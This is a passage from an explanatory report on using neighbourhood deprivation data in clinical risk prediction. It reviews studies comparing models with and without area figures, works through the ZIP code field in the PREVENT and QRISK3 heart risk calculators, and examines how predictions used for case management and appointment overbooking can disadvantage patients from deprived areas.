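These studies have limits. The Kaiser patients all had access to the same health system, and a year is a short time for a neighbourhood to affect someone's health. Schuler and colleagues think area data may be more useful for longer forecasts. Their basic model was also hard to improve, since even 18 more clinical variables, such as blood sugar and body mass index, added almost nothing. The Boston patients mostly came from one part of one state, so their county figures varied little. The All of Us figures described whole three-digit ZIP areas.

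Schuler and colleagues also argue that if neighbourhood data helped any group of patients, the overall result would have improved a little. That is doubtful for small groups. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. If a group makes up 5% of the patients with the outcome and 5% of those without, only 0.25% of the pairs have both members in the group. Raising the AUC within that group from 0.70 to 0.80 would then add only 0.00025 to the overall AUC through those pairs. Pairs with one member in the group could add more, but the gain could still be lost when the AUC is rounded.

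Yang and colleagues looked for such gains in five groups of diabetic patients, including Black patients and patients over 75. They counted significant changes in calibration, false positives and the share of cases found, for three outcomes and nine combinations of clinical and area data. Of the 405 comparisons, 19 showed improvement and 14 showed deterioration. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant changes at the 5% level they used, so the evidence that area data help these groups is weak.

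### Calibration in the intensive care study

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration is how closely its predicted risks match the observed rates. A model that gives every patient double their true risk still ranks them perfectly, but a hospital that used its predicted risks to decide whom to treat would treat too many people.

In the intensive care study, adding area data sometimes improved calibration. For death in hospital, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and the false positive rate fell from 9% to 4%. For readmission, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.35. But in both cases the model identified a smaller share of the patients who died or were readmitted.

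A gap of 0.35 is very large when only 6% of patients come back within 30 days. The neck surgery study had the same problem. Mittal and colleagues trained their models to give extra weight to the less common outcome, and one model predicted an average risk of 46% when about 15% of patients returned. A simple recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the observed rates, cut the gap from 0.313 to 0.033 without new data.

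The gains in the intensive care study may therefore come from the model predicting lower risks for almost everyone. That would reduce both false positives and detected cases without changing the ranking, as Yang and colleagues observed. A hospital should recalibrate both versions of a model before attributing better calibration to the area figure.

### Risk scores that combine personal and area data

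Area and personal measures overlap only partly. In Limburg and colleagues' data, the correlations between them ranged from 0.11 to 0.33, so a model with both could do better than a model with only one.

Skarda, Cookson and Gilbert (2025), in *Does household income predict health and educational outcomes in childhood*, tested whether neighbourhood data improve risk prediction in 15,367 children born in the United Kingdom around 2001. They sorted the children into fifths by household income before age six and into fifths by neighbourhood deprivation, then compared five outcomes at age 17. The model that combined both measures had the highest AUC for all five outcomes. Household income was a stronger predictor than neighbourhood deprivation for every outcome except obesity.

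Neighbourhood deprivation was a weaker predictor once the model included household income. Children from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods were 2.2 times as likely to smoke at 17 as children from the least deprived. Adding household income reduced this ratio to 1.1, which Skarda and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. The ratio for income changed little, from 3.8 to 3.6. For poor school results, the neighbourhood ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.5 but could still be distinguished from no effect.

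American researchers have built similar scores from the All of Us survey. *Quantifying Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, a 2025 preprint, combined people's own answers with area figures to estimate the risk of nine chronic conditions. Many of the scores performed better with both kinds of data than with one. The 2026 version, *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction* (Cromer, Hysong and colleagues, 2026), adds that income and education generally captured most of what the longer set of personal questions could contribute, so a hospital may get much of the benefit by asking about those two. Another 2025 preprint, *A Scalable Framework to Integrate Social Determinants of Health*, reduced more than 100 social, behavioural and environmental variables to a few summary scores for 171,614 people. The scores improved predictions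 for six diseases beyond what demographic and genetic data achieved.

### Why the results fit together

The studies started from models that included different information about patients. Limburg and colleagues' models contained almost nothing about the patient's health, the All of Us preprint on six diseases started from demographics and genes, and Schuler and colleagues started from a year of diagnoses. If living in a deprived area makes diabetes more likely, an area figure helps predict who has it. Once the diagnosis is in the record, the area figure adds little to a forecast of next year's admissions, because the diagnosis already provides much of the same information.

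How much neighbourhood data improve a prediction also depends on the outcome. Whether someone has a chronic condition reflects decades of circumstances, while an intensive care patient's chance of dying this week depends mostly on how ill they are now.

For this reason, an area figure should improve predictions most for patients with little in their records, such as new patients with no recorded diagnoses. None of the studies that compared predictions with and without area data tested that group separately, so a hospital would have to run that test itself.

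Some results still conflict. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* reports that social data substantially improved predictions of readmission, and cites as evidence the large share of the model's output that came from social factors. That share is poor evidence of a gain, because a model can use an area figure for information that it would otherwise have taken from the clinical data. Mittal and colleagues used the same kind of analysis, which divides each prediction among the variables that produced it. The tract's vulnerability scores ranked among the top contributors, but the model did no better with them than without them.

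### Running the test with and without the area figure

The hospital, or a vendor using the hospital's data, fits the same kind of model with and without the area figure. Both versions should use the same patients and outcome, and receive equal tuning effort. The version without the area figure should include every clinical variable that staff would have when the prediction is made, because a weak starting model can make an addition look more useful than it is. Neither version may include anything recorded later, such as a complication after discharge.

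Analysts then test both versions on patients whose data were not used to train either one. Mittal and colleagues repeated this over 50 random splits and used the same splits for both versions, so that neither could benefit from an easier set of patients. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones is also useful, because it is closer to how the hospital will use the tool. In Mittal and colleagues' main test of this kind, the AUC was 0.618 without the vulnerability scores and 0.574 with them.

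Each of the three comparisons that follow needs a confidence interval for the difference between the versions, because the versions' separate intervals can overlap even when one version is reliably better.

| Comparison | What to calculate | Reason to leave the area figure out |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Difference in AUC on unseen patients | The interval excludes any gain large enough to matter |
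| Calibration | Predicted against observed rates, after recalibrating both versions | Recalibration alone gives the same result |
| Treatment | Number of patients who cross the treatment threshold, and how many of them had the outcome | Few patients cross, or those who move up do no worse than those who move down |

The third comparison matters most to the person who has to decide, because a change in AUC does not show whose care would change. Suppose the hospital offers a home visit to patients with a predicted readmission risk of 20% or more. At that threshold, staff accept four unnecessary visits for each useful one, so analysts calculate the net benefit by subtracting a quarter of the number of unnecessary visits from the number of useful ones.

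A hypothetical group of 5,000 clinically similar discharged patients includes 1,000 who live in highly deprived areas. As in the heart failure example, 22% of those 1,000 return to hospital, compared with 16% of the other 4,000. Without the area figure, the model gives everyone the average risk of 17.2%, and nobody gets a visit. With it, all 1,000 patients from deprived areas get a visit, of whom 220 would have returned to hospital and 780 would not. The net benefit is 220 − 780 ÷ 4, or 25. The AUC rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, so a small change in AUC can still be useful when many patients' predicted risks are close to the threshold.

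In a real hospital, patients also differ in age and diagnoses, so the neighbourhood figure moves far fewer of them across the decision threshold. The clinical data may also be too weak for any version of the model to help. Mittal and colleagues calculated net benefit over a range of thresholds and found no positive net benefit at the clinically relevant ones.

### Why an overall accuracy figure cannot reveal the ecological error

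Now suppose two hospitals each have 5,000 patients like these. At each hospital, half of the 1,000 patients from deprived areas are better off than their neighbours and half are worse off. The model gives all 1,000 a risk of 22%.

| Patients from deprived areas who came back | 500 better-off | 500 worse-off | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model | 110 | 110 | 220 |
| Hospital A | 110 | 110 | 220 |
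| Hospital B | 70 | 150 | 220 |

At Hospital A, the neighbourhood figure is correct for every resident. At Hospital B, the true risk is 14% for better-off residents and 30% for worse-off ones, so the predicted 22% is wrong for all of them. Yet AUC, calibration and net benefit are identical at the two hospitals. They depend only on how many patients received each predicted risk and how many of those came back, and these numbers are the same at both. Checking calibration tract by tract would not reveal the difference either if every tract had the same mix of residents.

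This is the problem Robinson described. The earlier formula for an individual's error implies that errors for residents above and below the area average cancel out, and only data on residents' own circumstances reveal them.

No overall figure shows this loss. At Hospital B, visiting only the 500 worse-off residents would halve the number of visits and give a net benefit of 150 − 350 ÷ 4, or 62.5. Visiting the better-off residents does more harm than good by the hospital's own threshold.

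Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found errors that cancel in this way in synthetic data generated from real patients' records. They converted a commercial care-management score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The average prediction was 1.35 and the true average was 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest group, which made up a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high for the four healthier groups. They grouped patients by clinical similarity, but errors can cancel in the same way among residents of a neighbourhood.

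### Checking calibration within areas

The within-area check compares better-off and worse-off patients from the same tract. It needs one fact about each patient's own circumstances, such as an answer about money from the social risk questionnaire. Insurance type is a rough substitute that most hospitals already have on file.

For each patient, an analyst subtracts the outcome (1 if the patient came back, 0 if not) from the predicted risk. Within each tract, the analyst averages these errors separately for better-off and worse-off patients and subtracts one average from the other. The analyst then averages the differences over all tracts, giving more weight to tracts with plenty of both kinds of patient and leaving out tracts with only one kind.

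Comparing the two groups within tracts removes the differences between places, which would remain in a comparison across the whole hospital. This matters because, as Modenesi and colleagues point out, a gap between groups can arise because one group is concentrated where the model is wrong for everyone, or because the model is wrong in different ways for similar people.

At Hospital B, the model's prediction is 8 percentage points too high for better-off residents of deprived areas and 8 points too low for worse-off ones, a gap of 16 points. The gap is also 16 points without the area figure. That version of the model predicts 17.2% for everyone, which is 3.2 points too high for the better-off residents and 12.8 points too low for the others. Closing the gap takes information about the patients themselves, because an area figure adds the same amount to the prediction for every resident of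 an area and so shifts both errors equally.

Skarda and colleagues' results show how large such gaps can be. In the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, 18.4% of children had poor school results, but among the poorest children there the figure was 61.9% (confidence interval about 45% to 79%). A prediction based on neighbourhood alone would have been right for these neighbourhoods as a whole but more than 40 percentage points too low for their poorest children.

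A single tract rarely has enough patients for a reliable answer, so the analyst can group tracts into fifths by deprivation and report the average gap for each fifth. Modenesi and colleagues test a group only if each side of the comparison has at least 100 patients, with at least 10 expected to have the outcome and at least 10 expected not to. They calculate these expected numbers from the predictions, so the results cannot influence which groups they test. They also use separate data to form the groups and to test them.

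With those minimums, the test can detect only large errors. If the risk is near 20% and each group has 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 11 points either way. Narrowing it to 4 points takes about 770 patients per group. A hospital that has already asked 1,280 patients about social risks, 384 of whom reported one, would get an interval of about 5 points either way, provided it knows every patient's outcome. Comparing patients only within the same tract widens the interval further.

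The model may still treat neighbours incorrectly even if the gap does not differ clearly from zero. An interval from −3 to +4 points rules out a large average gap, but one from −10 to +12 is consistent with an error big enough to move a patient well past the threshold for a home visit. With the wider interval, the hospital would need to question more patients before relying on the model.

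## Worked example: the ZIP code field in heart risk calculators

All the weights in PREVENT, the heart risk calculator that Downie and colleagues tested in Baltimore, are public, so readers can see how it uses neighbourhood data. Doctors use it to estimate the chance that an adult aged 30 to 79 who has never had cardiovascular disease will develop it within 10 or 30 years. An optional field takes the patient's ZIP code. The software looks up the Social Deprivation Index (SDI) for that ZIP code and raises the estimate if the area is deprived.

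This is predictor use, since the weight on the ZIP code comes from what happened to individual patients.

### Fitting the equations

*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 3,281,919 adults from 25 data sets covering 1992 to 2017. Some were patients of large health systems, others volunteers in research cohorts such as the Framingham Heart Study. The researchers fitted separate equations for women and men in each data set, then combined the results. The inputs are age, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, kidney function, and use of blood pressure drugs or statins. The main outcome, total cardiovascular disease, covers heart attack, stroke and heart failure.

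Follow-up averaged only 4.8 years, too short to observe ten-year risk directly. Khan and colleagues therefore measured time by age, so that someone observed from 50 to 55 and someone else from 55 to 60 both contribute to the estimate of a 50-year-old's ten-year risk. They also allowed for the chance of dying from something else first. They tested the equations on another 3,330,085 people from 21 data sets, where the median C-statistic was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men.

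Only some of the data sets included the SDI. Downie and colleagues point out that the version with the ZIP code is therefore based on data from fewer people, and that about 80% of PREVENT's participants were white.

### Why race is out and the ZIP code is in

The Pooled Cohort Equations, which PREVENT replaces, had separate weights for Black and white patients. In *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*, Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) explain that the group decided to exclude race before it fitted the new equations. They describe race as a social construct that stands in for many different experiences, and they worry that including it could suggest a biological difference and lead doctors to treat people differently by race. They wanted instead to measure the social conditions behind the difference in risk, and they cite QRISK, a British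 calculator that already used a deprivation score.

Their data sources had no standard record of patients' own income, education or experiences of discrimination. They had ZIP codes for some patients, so they included the SDI. They call this "only a first step" and say future equations should include people's own circumstances.

Like race, the ZIP code has the weakness of standing in for experiences that nobody measured. It is less likely than race to be mistaken for biology, and patients can change it. But a doctor who would not infer a patient's income from their race has no better reason to infer it from their ZIP code.

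### What the extra inputs gained

PREVENT has two other optional inputs, a urine test for kidney damage and a blood test for long-term blood sugar (HbA1c). Adding both of these and the ZIP code to the basic equations raised the C-statistic by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one person who develops the disease and one who does not, the equations with all three inputs rank four or five more correctly. Razavi reports that no single added input raised the C-statistic by more than 0.004. Adding a coronary calcium score, which comes from a scan of the heart's arteries, to the older Pooled Cohort Equations raised their C-statistic by 0.09.

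Adding predictors to a model that already includes the main causes of a disease normally improves it only slightly. QR4, a newer British algorithm, added seven conditions for both sexes and two more for women, but its C-statistic was only 0.004 higher than its predecessor's in women and 0.002 higher in men, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*. How patients rank by risk depends mostly on age. Going from 40 to 70 adds about 2.3 to the sum from which PREVENT calculates a man's risk, while the ZIP code can add at most 0.29.

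An addition of 0.29 can still matter a great deal to one patient.

### One man and two ZIP codes

The example patient is a 60-year-old man with a total cholesterol of 200 mg/dL, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 45 mg/dL and a systolic blood pressure of 134 mmHg. He does not smoke, has no diabetes, has normal kidney function (an eGFR of 90) and takes neither blood pressure drugs nor statins. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the weights for the SDI version of the ten-year equations. The equations use cholesterol in mmol/L, so his total cholesterol becomes 5.17 and his HDL 1.16.

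| Part of the sum | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant for men | −3.1596 |
| Age: 0.7756 × (60 − 55) ÷ 10 | +0.3878 |
| Non-HDL cholesterol: 0.0715 × (5.17 − 1.16 − 3.5) | +0.0364 |
| HDL cholesterol: −0.0977 × (1.16 − 1.3) ÷ 0.3 | +0.0444 |
| Blood pressure: 0.3236 × (134 − 130) ÷ 20 | +0.0647 |
| Adjustments of the last three for age | −0.0275 |
| Sum, x | −2.6538 |

His other answers contribute nothing. The risk is eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ), which gives 6.6%.

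The ZIP code then adds a fixed amount to x. *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)*, one of several free implementations, groups ZIP codes by SDI. Those in the three least deprived tenths add nothing. The next three tenths add 0.0889 for men and 0.1443 for women, and the four most deprived tenths add 0.2919 for men and 0.2421 for women.

| ZIP code field | x | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least deprived three tenths | −2.654 | 6.6% |
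| Middle three tenths | −2.565 | 7.1% |
| Most deprived four tenths | −2.362 | 8.6% |
| Left blank, basic equations | −2.527 | 7.4% |

A man in one of the most deprived ZIP codes has 34% higher odds of cardiovascular disease than an otherwise identical man in one of the least deprived. Being four years older would raise his odds by the same amount. Smoking would raise his risk only slightly more than that, from 6.6% to 9.0%.

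*An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* (Mayer, 2026) includes a test case for the basic equations, in which a 50-year-old woman with diabetes and a blood pressure of 160 should have a calculated risk of 14.7%. MDCalc's weights produce the same figure.

Because the calculator groups the tenths, the man's risk rises from 7.1% to 8.6% if a data update moves his ZIP code from the sixth tenth to the seventh, but a move from the seventh to the tenth would not change his risk. The documentation for *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)* warns that its ZIP code lookup is "slightly off" and advises users to enter the SDI tenth themselves.

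Some ZIP codes have no SDI. PREVENT's SDI version has a weight for a missing index, which would give this man 7.6%. When the SDI is missing, Mayer's program uses the basic equations, which give 7.4%, unless the patient has both optional test results. The two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold that decides his treatment, though neither method is wrong.

### The treatment thresholds

The 2025 US blood pressure guideline uses ten-year PREVENT risk to determine when people with mildly raised blood pressure should start drugs. According to the American Heart Association's answers to common questions about PREVENT, the rule applies to people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89 who do not have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. At a risk of 7.5% or more, the guideline recommends starting drugs. Below that, it recommends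 three to six months of lifestyle changes, then drugs if the pressure is still too high.

With a ZIP code from one of the most deprived areas, the man's calculated risk is 8.6% and the recommendation is to start drugs now, whereas with one from the least deprived areas, it is 6.6% and the recommendation is a trial of diet and exercise. ZIP code can change the recommendation in the same way for any man whose risk would be between 5.7% and 7.5% in a low-deprivation ZIP code, and for any woman whose risk there would be between 6.0% and 7.5%.

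A wrong ZIP code does limited harm here because the man will get the drugs within a few months anyway if his blood pressure stays at 130 or above. MDCalc also notes that nobody has tested prospectively whether the treatment thresholds for PREVENT are the best ones, so 7.5% is not a precise boundary between people who benefit from early treatment and people who don't.

The 2026 cholesterol guideline uses PREVENT's estimate for atherosclerotic disease, which covers heart attack and stroke but not heart failure. It recommends a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and considers one reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion with the patient. The basic equation gives this man 4.9%. MDCalc lists the SDI weights only for total cardiovascular disease, but Mayer's program also has an SDI version for atherosclerotic disease. An increase of about 2% in his odds would take him to 5%.

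The guidelines don't require the ZIP code. The Heart Association lists the SDI as optional, and its account of the two guidelines gives the outcome to predict and the threshold but does not mention the ZIP code. Two clinics can both follow the blood pressure guideline and give this man different advice if only one fills in the field. His predicted risk is 7.4% with the field blank, and entering a deprived ZIP code means he would start the drugs sooner. If his systolic pressure were 136, the basic equations would give 7.6%, and entering a low-deprivation ZIP code would lower that to 6.7% and delay the drugs.

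Often nobody will deliberately decide whether to use the field. AAFP's *Advancing Risk Prediction for Cardiovascular Disease*, written for family doctors, notes that nearly every electronic record already holds a ZIP code, so software can fill it in automatically. PREVENT also reports a "risk age" and a percentile among people of the same age and sex. Both are valid only for the basic equations, so they do not reflect the ZIP code even when the main risk figure does.

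### The same man in Britain

NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends the QRISK3 calculator for deciding who should be offered a statin. QRISK3 uses a Townsend score, which combines four census figures for the area around the patient's postcode: unemployment, overcrowding, and the shares of households that have no car and that do not own their home. Scores run from about −6 to 11, and higher scores mean more deprivation. A British postcode covers only about 15 addresses, and the census area used for the score is far smaller than a US ZIP code area, so its residents are probably more alike.

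ClinRisk (2017), the company behind the calculator, has published the source code. The program adds up the weights that apply to the patient to get a total, a, and calculates the risk as 1 − S^exp(a). S is the chance of staying free of the disease for ten years when a is zero, which is 0.9773 for men. We also assume that the 60-year-old man is white, has a body mass index of 27 and no family history of early heart disease, and that his blood pressure varies between readings by an average amount.

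| Townsend score | a | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| −4, an affluent area | 1.491 | 9.7% |
| 6, a deprived area | 1.763 | 12.5% |

NICE recommends offering a statin when risk is 10% or more, so his postcode can move him across this threshold too. His QRISK3 risk is not directly comparable with his PREVENT risk, because QRISK3 does not count heart failure and was fitted to British patients. But the deprivation term has a similar effect in both, multiplying his rate of disease by 1.31 in QRISK3 and his odds by 1.34 in PREVENT.

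PREVENT adds the same amount for a deprived ZIP code at 31 as at 79, while QRISK3 changes the weight of the Townsend score with age. QRISK3's published weights imply the following ratios for a patient whose score is ten points higher than an otherwise identical patient's.

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.19 | 1.39 |
| 60 | 1.66 | 1.31 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

By age 80, the postcode makes almost no difference to the QRISK3 score. One possible reason is that people in deprived areas who reach that age without heart disease are unusually healthy. If American neighbourhoods follow a similar pattern, PREVENT's single weight adds too much risk for older patients in deprived ZIP codes and too little for younger ones. The deprivation term is also larger for women in QRISK3, but larger for men in PREVENT's most deprived group. This difference probably comes from the size of the areas,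 the index used, and patient characteristics the equations leave out, rather than from poverty itself working so differently in the two countries.

QRISK3 uses the Townsend score as a continuous number, so it has no jump like the one between the sixth and seventh tenths. It also keeps ethnicity as an input alongside deprivation.

Scotland's ASSIGN score includes deprivation, while SCORE2, used elsewhere in Europe, does not. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that leaving deprivation out may widen health inequalities, because deprivation is known to be linked to heart disease. That is a good reason to include it, but it does not settle whether to measure the patient's own deprivation or the area's.

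### Adding the patient's own circumstances

In a 2024 study, researchers tested whether adding individual and area-level social factors improved the Pooled Cohort Equations. Area factors alone modestly improved calibration but did not change discrimination. Adding both kinds modestly improved discrimination and calibration in Black participants (the C-statistic rose by 0.0051, 95% confidence interval 0.0011 to 0.0126) and improved calibration in white participants. Adding individual factors to the version of PREVENT that already included the SDI modestly improved calibration but not discrimination.

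Their results also show that measuring something for a person is different from measuring it for their area. In one comparison, the hazard ratio (which compares the rates of disease in two groups) was 1.61 for a person's own unemployment and 1.25 for unemployment in the area.

The Baltimore study found a threefold gap in cardiovascular deaths between unemployed and employed people with the same PREVENT score. This finding rests on few deaths, but it suggests that two people with the same score can have very different risks for reasons that neither blood tests nor ZIP codes measure.

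Researchers have tested PREVENT with and without the SDI in Kaiser Permanente members in their thirties, following them for about ten years. At that age, a ZIP code is unlikely to change a treatment decision based on ten-year risk, even though patients' short medical histories might make it seem especially useful. If the man in the example were 35, with the same test results, his risk would be 1.1% in one of the least deprived ZIP codes and 1.5% in one of the most deprived, both far below 7.5%.

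Poverty can raise the risk of heart disease through smoking, blood pressure and diabetes, which the equations already include, so these modest gains don't mean that personal circumstances are unimportant.

### What the ZIP code term means for a particular patient

Taken literally, the extra 0.2919 means that among men with the same age, test results and habits, those living in the most deprived 40% of ZIP codes had about 34% higher odds of developing cardiovascular disease than those in the least deprived 30%. The man with the 8.6% risk is in the first group, so the figure is a legitimate estimate for him when nothing else is known.

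The man's ZIP code does not show that he is poor or that his surroundings cause his higher risk. The American Heart Association's *Top Take Home Messages for Clinicians Using the PREVENT Equations* (2026) nevertheless describes the ZIP code as identifying people at higher risk "due to their environment". If he moved to a low-deprivation ZIP code, the calculator would immediately lower its estimate of his risk from 8.6% to 6.6%, even though his arteries would be the same.

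The size of its errors for individuals depends on how much of the gap between ZIP codes comes from residents' own circumstances. Nobody has published that split for PREVENT, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose half of the men like him in the most deprived ZIP codes have low incomes, compared with a fifth of those in the least deprived. If personal income explains the whole gap between 6.6% and 8.6%, the true risks are 12.0% for men with low incomes and 5.2% for the others, wherever they live. If income explains half of the gap and the place explains the rest, the errors are smaller.

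| Man | PREVENT with ZIP code | True risk if income explains all of the gap | True risk if income explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off, deprived ZIP code | 8.6% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Poor, deprived ZIP code | 8.6% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Well off, low-deprivation ZIP code | 6.6% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Poor, low-deprivation ZIP code | 6.6% | 12.0% | 9.3% |

In both scenarios, the well-off man in the deprived ZIP code gets a recommendation to start drugs that his own risk does not justify, while the poor man in the better-off ZIP code gets no recommendation even though his risk justifies one. If the place explained the whole gap, PREVENT would estimate the risk of all four men correctly.

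Leaving the field blank gives all four men a risk of 7.4%. This is closer to the truth for the two who differ from most of their neighbours and further from it for the other two. It puts the poor man in the deprived ZIP code below the treatment threshold when he should be above it. The poor man in the better-off ZIP code also stays below the threshold, though the error in his estimate is smaller. At least half the men in this example resemble their neighbours in income, so entering the ZIP code improves the predictions on average, although it makes them worse for those who don't.

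Khan and colleagues assessed calibration across levels of the SDI, but that would not reveal these errors, because they cancel out among residents, as they did at Hospital B. They also caution that every estimate is a population average that may be too high or too low for a particular person, and advise doctors to consider each patient's circumstances. PREVENT has no field for those circumstances. A doctor also cannot correct the score by entering the ZIP code of a place that better matches the patient's income, because the SDI's weight was fitted to where people live.

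A doctor can, however, check whether the ZIP code matters for a patient by running the calculator with the field filled in and again with it blank. If both results fall on the same side of the treatment threshold, the ZIP code makes no difference to the treatment. If they don't, the patient's own answers about money, work and access to food and medicines are relevant to the decision. If doubt remains, a coronary calcium scan can give direct evidence about the patient's own arteries.

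## Checking who gains and who loses from the prediction

With PREVENT, a man can start blood pressure drugs a few months earlier because he lives in a deprived ZIP code. With other tools he would get less help for the same reason, even if they weighted the ZIP code just as accurately, because the harm comes from what staff do with the prediction. A buyer therefore has to check what action each prediction leads to, and which patients get more help and which get less.

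### The length-of-stay model at the University of Chicago

Hospital stays are expensive, and some patients who are well enough to leave stay on because something delays their discharge. According to Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began building a model at the end of 2017 to predict how long inpatients would stay. The patients most likely to leave early would get a case manager to clear any remaining obstacles.

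The team trained the model on three years of records, using only clinical data at first. Marshall Chin, a physician at the hospital who worked on the project, says in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that adding patients' ZIP codes made the model better at identifying short stays. Comparing accuracy with and without ZIP codes therefore favoured including them.

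The scientists then looked into why ZIP codes predicted length of stay, and found that those linked to longer stays were in poor and predominantly African American neighbourhoods. Patients from richer, mostly white areas had shorter predicted stays, so they would have had priority for case managers.

Even a modest weight on ZIP code can shift case management places from poor areas to richer ones. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, half of them from poor ZIP codes, and case managers can take the 200 with the shortest predicted stays. In both halves, predictions from clinical data are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 2. Without the ZIP code, each half gets 100 places. If the ZIP code adds a quarter of a day for patients from poor areas and subtracts a quarter of a day for the others, the poor areas get 83 places and the richer ones 117.

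Nordling reports that the team could not explain the longer stays. Patients from the poorer areas may have arrived sicker, or may have been less likely to get the drugs they needed. Illness on arrival probably doesn't fully explain the longer stays. *Racial disparities in length of stay among severely ill patients* matched Black and white patients on clinical presentation, and Black patients with sepsis still stayed 1.26 days longer. If some of the extra days in Chicago were avoidable, the model would have steered case managers away from the patients with the most avoidable delay.

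Chin says the data team was horrified. It went to the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion, James Williams, and its Diversity and Equity Committee, and together they designed a checklist for building and deploying models. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote, gives a general version. Before launch, builders should review the model's goal with the patients it could disadvantage, look for past inequities in the training data, and measure both how accurate the predictions are and who receives the resource. They should keep measuring after launch.

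For case managers, Chin suggests equal allocation, which means changing the cut-offs so that each group gets its proportionate share. In the example above, separate cut-offs for the two halves would restore the 100/100 split. The hospital could also have offered case managers to the patients with the longest predicted stays. With the same ZIP code weight, more help would then have gone to poor neighbourhoods, though a case manager may free fewer beds by working with patients who stay long because they are very ill.

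The choice of outcome can make a programme disadvantage the people it is meant to help. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* describes a commercial tool that selected patients for extra care by using past spending to measure illness. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they faced more barriers to care, so those who qualified had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the white patients who did. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining on biological data instead of insurance claims cut the bias by 84%. Predictions based on a patient's address can mislead in the same way. Patients in deprived areas made fewer mental health visits in Knox and colleagues' data, so a tool that treated visits as a measure of need would lower their scores.

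### Double-booked appointments

Some clinics predict each patient's chance of missing an appointment and book a second patient into the slots most likely to go empty. Medical Economics (2025) describes one model that used the Area Deprivation Index, the distance from home to clinic and the daily temperature.

If a clinic books two patients into the same slot and each has a 30% chance of missing it, both turn up 49% of the time, and one of them has to wait. Seven in ten patients flagged at that risk would come. A patient who has never missed a visit can still have a raised risk score because of where she lives.

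*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling made them wait about 30% longer than other patients. Samorani told Healthcare Brew, in *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, that the risk reflects factors such as time off work, transport and childcare. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) warns of a vicious cycle in which double-booking leads to more missed visits, which raise the patient's predicted risk and lead to more double-booking.

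Other hospitals have used the same kind of prediction to offer help. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, examined the no-show tool in Epic's record software, according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review. The tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team rebuilt it without personal characteristics, but saw that earlier missed visits could result from a job that allows no time off. It gave up overbooking and used the predictions only for steps that benefit the patient. Missed visits fell by an average of 9% in 12 clinics compared with a year earlier, although other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

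MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a stronger test by phoning a random selection of patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15% and offering transport or a remote visit to those who expected trouble attending. *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (Case Western Reserve University, 2023) reports that Black patients who got a call had a 36% lower no-show rate than those who did not.

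| What the model predicts | What staff do | Likely effect of a deprived address |
|---|---|---|
| A short hospital stay | Send a case manager | Less help |
| A missed appointment | Book a second patient into the slot | A longer wait |
| A missed appointment | Phone and offer transport | More help |
| Heart disease within ten years | Start drugs sooner | Earlier treatment |
| Use of health care | Enrol the patient in a care programme | Less help if people there struggle to get care |

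Accuracy checks do not detect the difference between these rows. Medical Economics reports that the model with the deprivation index performed about equally well across sexes and racial groups. Such a model can still put more Black patients in double-booked slots because more of them miss appointments. Rajkomar and colleagues explain that equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal allocation are generally mathematically incompatible, so a hospital has to choose among them based on what action the prediction triggers. For overbooking, the figures to compare are the share of each group's patients in double-booked slots and their waiting times.

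### How a place variable carries race

Rajkomar and colleagues trace the racial pattern of American neighbourhoods to zoning laws, discriminatory mortgage lending, real estate agents' practices and the siting of public housing. These concentrated Black city dwellers in inferior housing. An address therefore gives a model information about race even if the model has no field for race.

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients are Black and 30% of all its patients live in ZIP codes that a model flags. Black patients make up 70% of those in the flagged codes. Out of every 100 patients, 21 of the 30 Black patients live in a flagged code (70%), compared with 9 of the 70 others (13%). The average effect of the flag on the gap between the two groups is

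weight × (share of Black patients flagged − share of other patients flagged)

Of the Black patients, 70% live in flagged codes, compared with 13% of the other patients. If the flag adds half a day to a predicted stay, it therefore adds 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.13), or about 0.29 days, to the gap in average predicted stay between the two groups. It would add nothing to the gap if both groups lived in flagged codes at the same rate. The 9 patients in flagged codes who are not Black get the same extra half-day as their Black neighbours.

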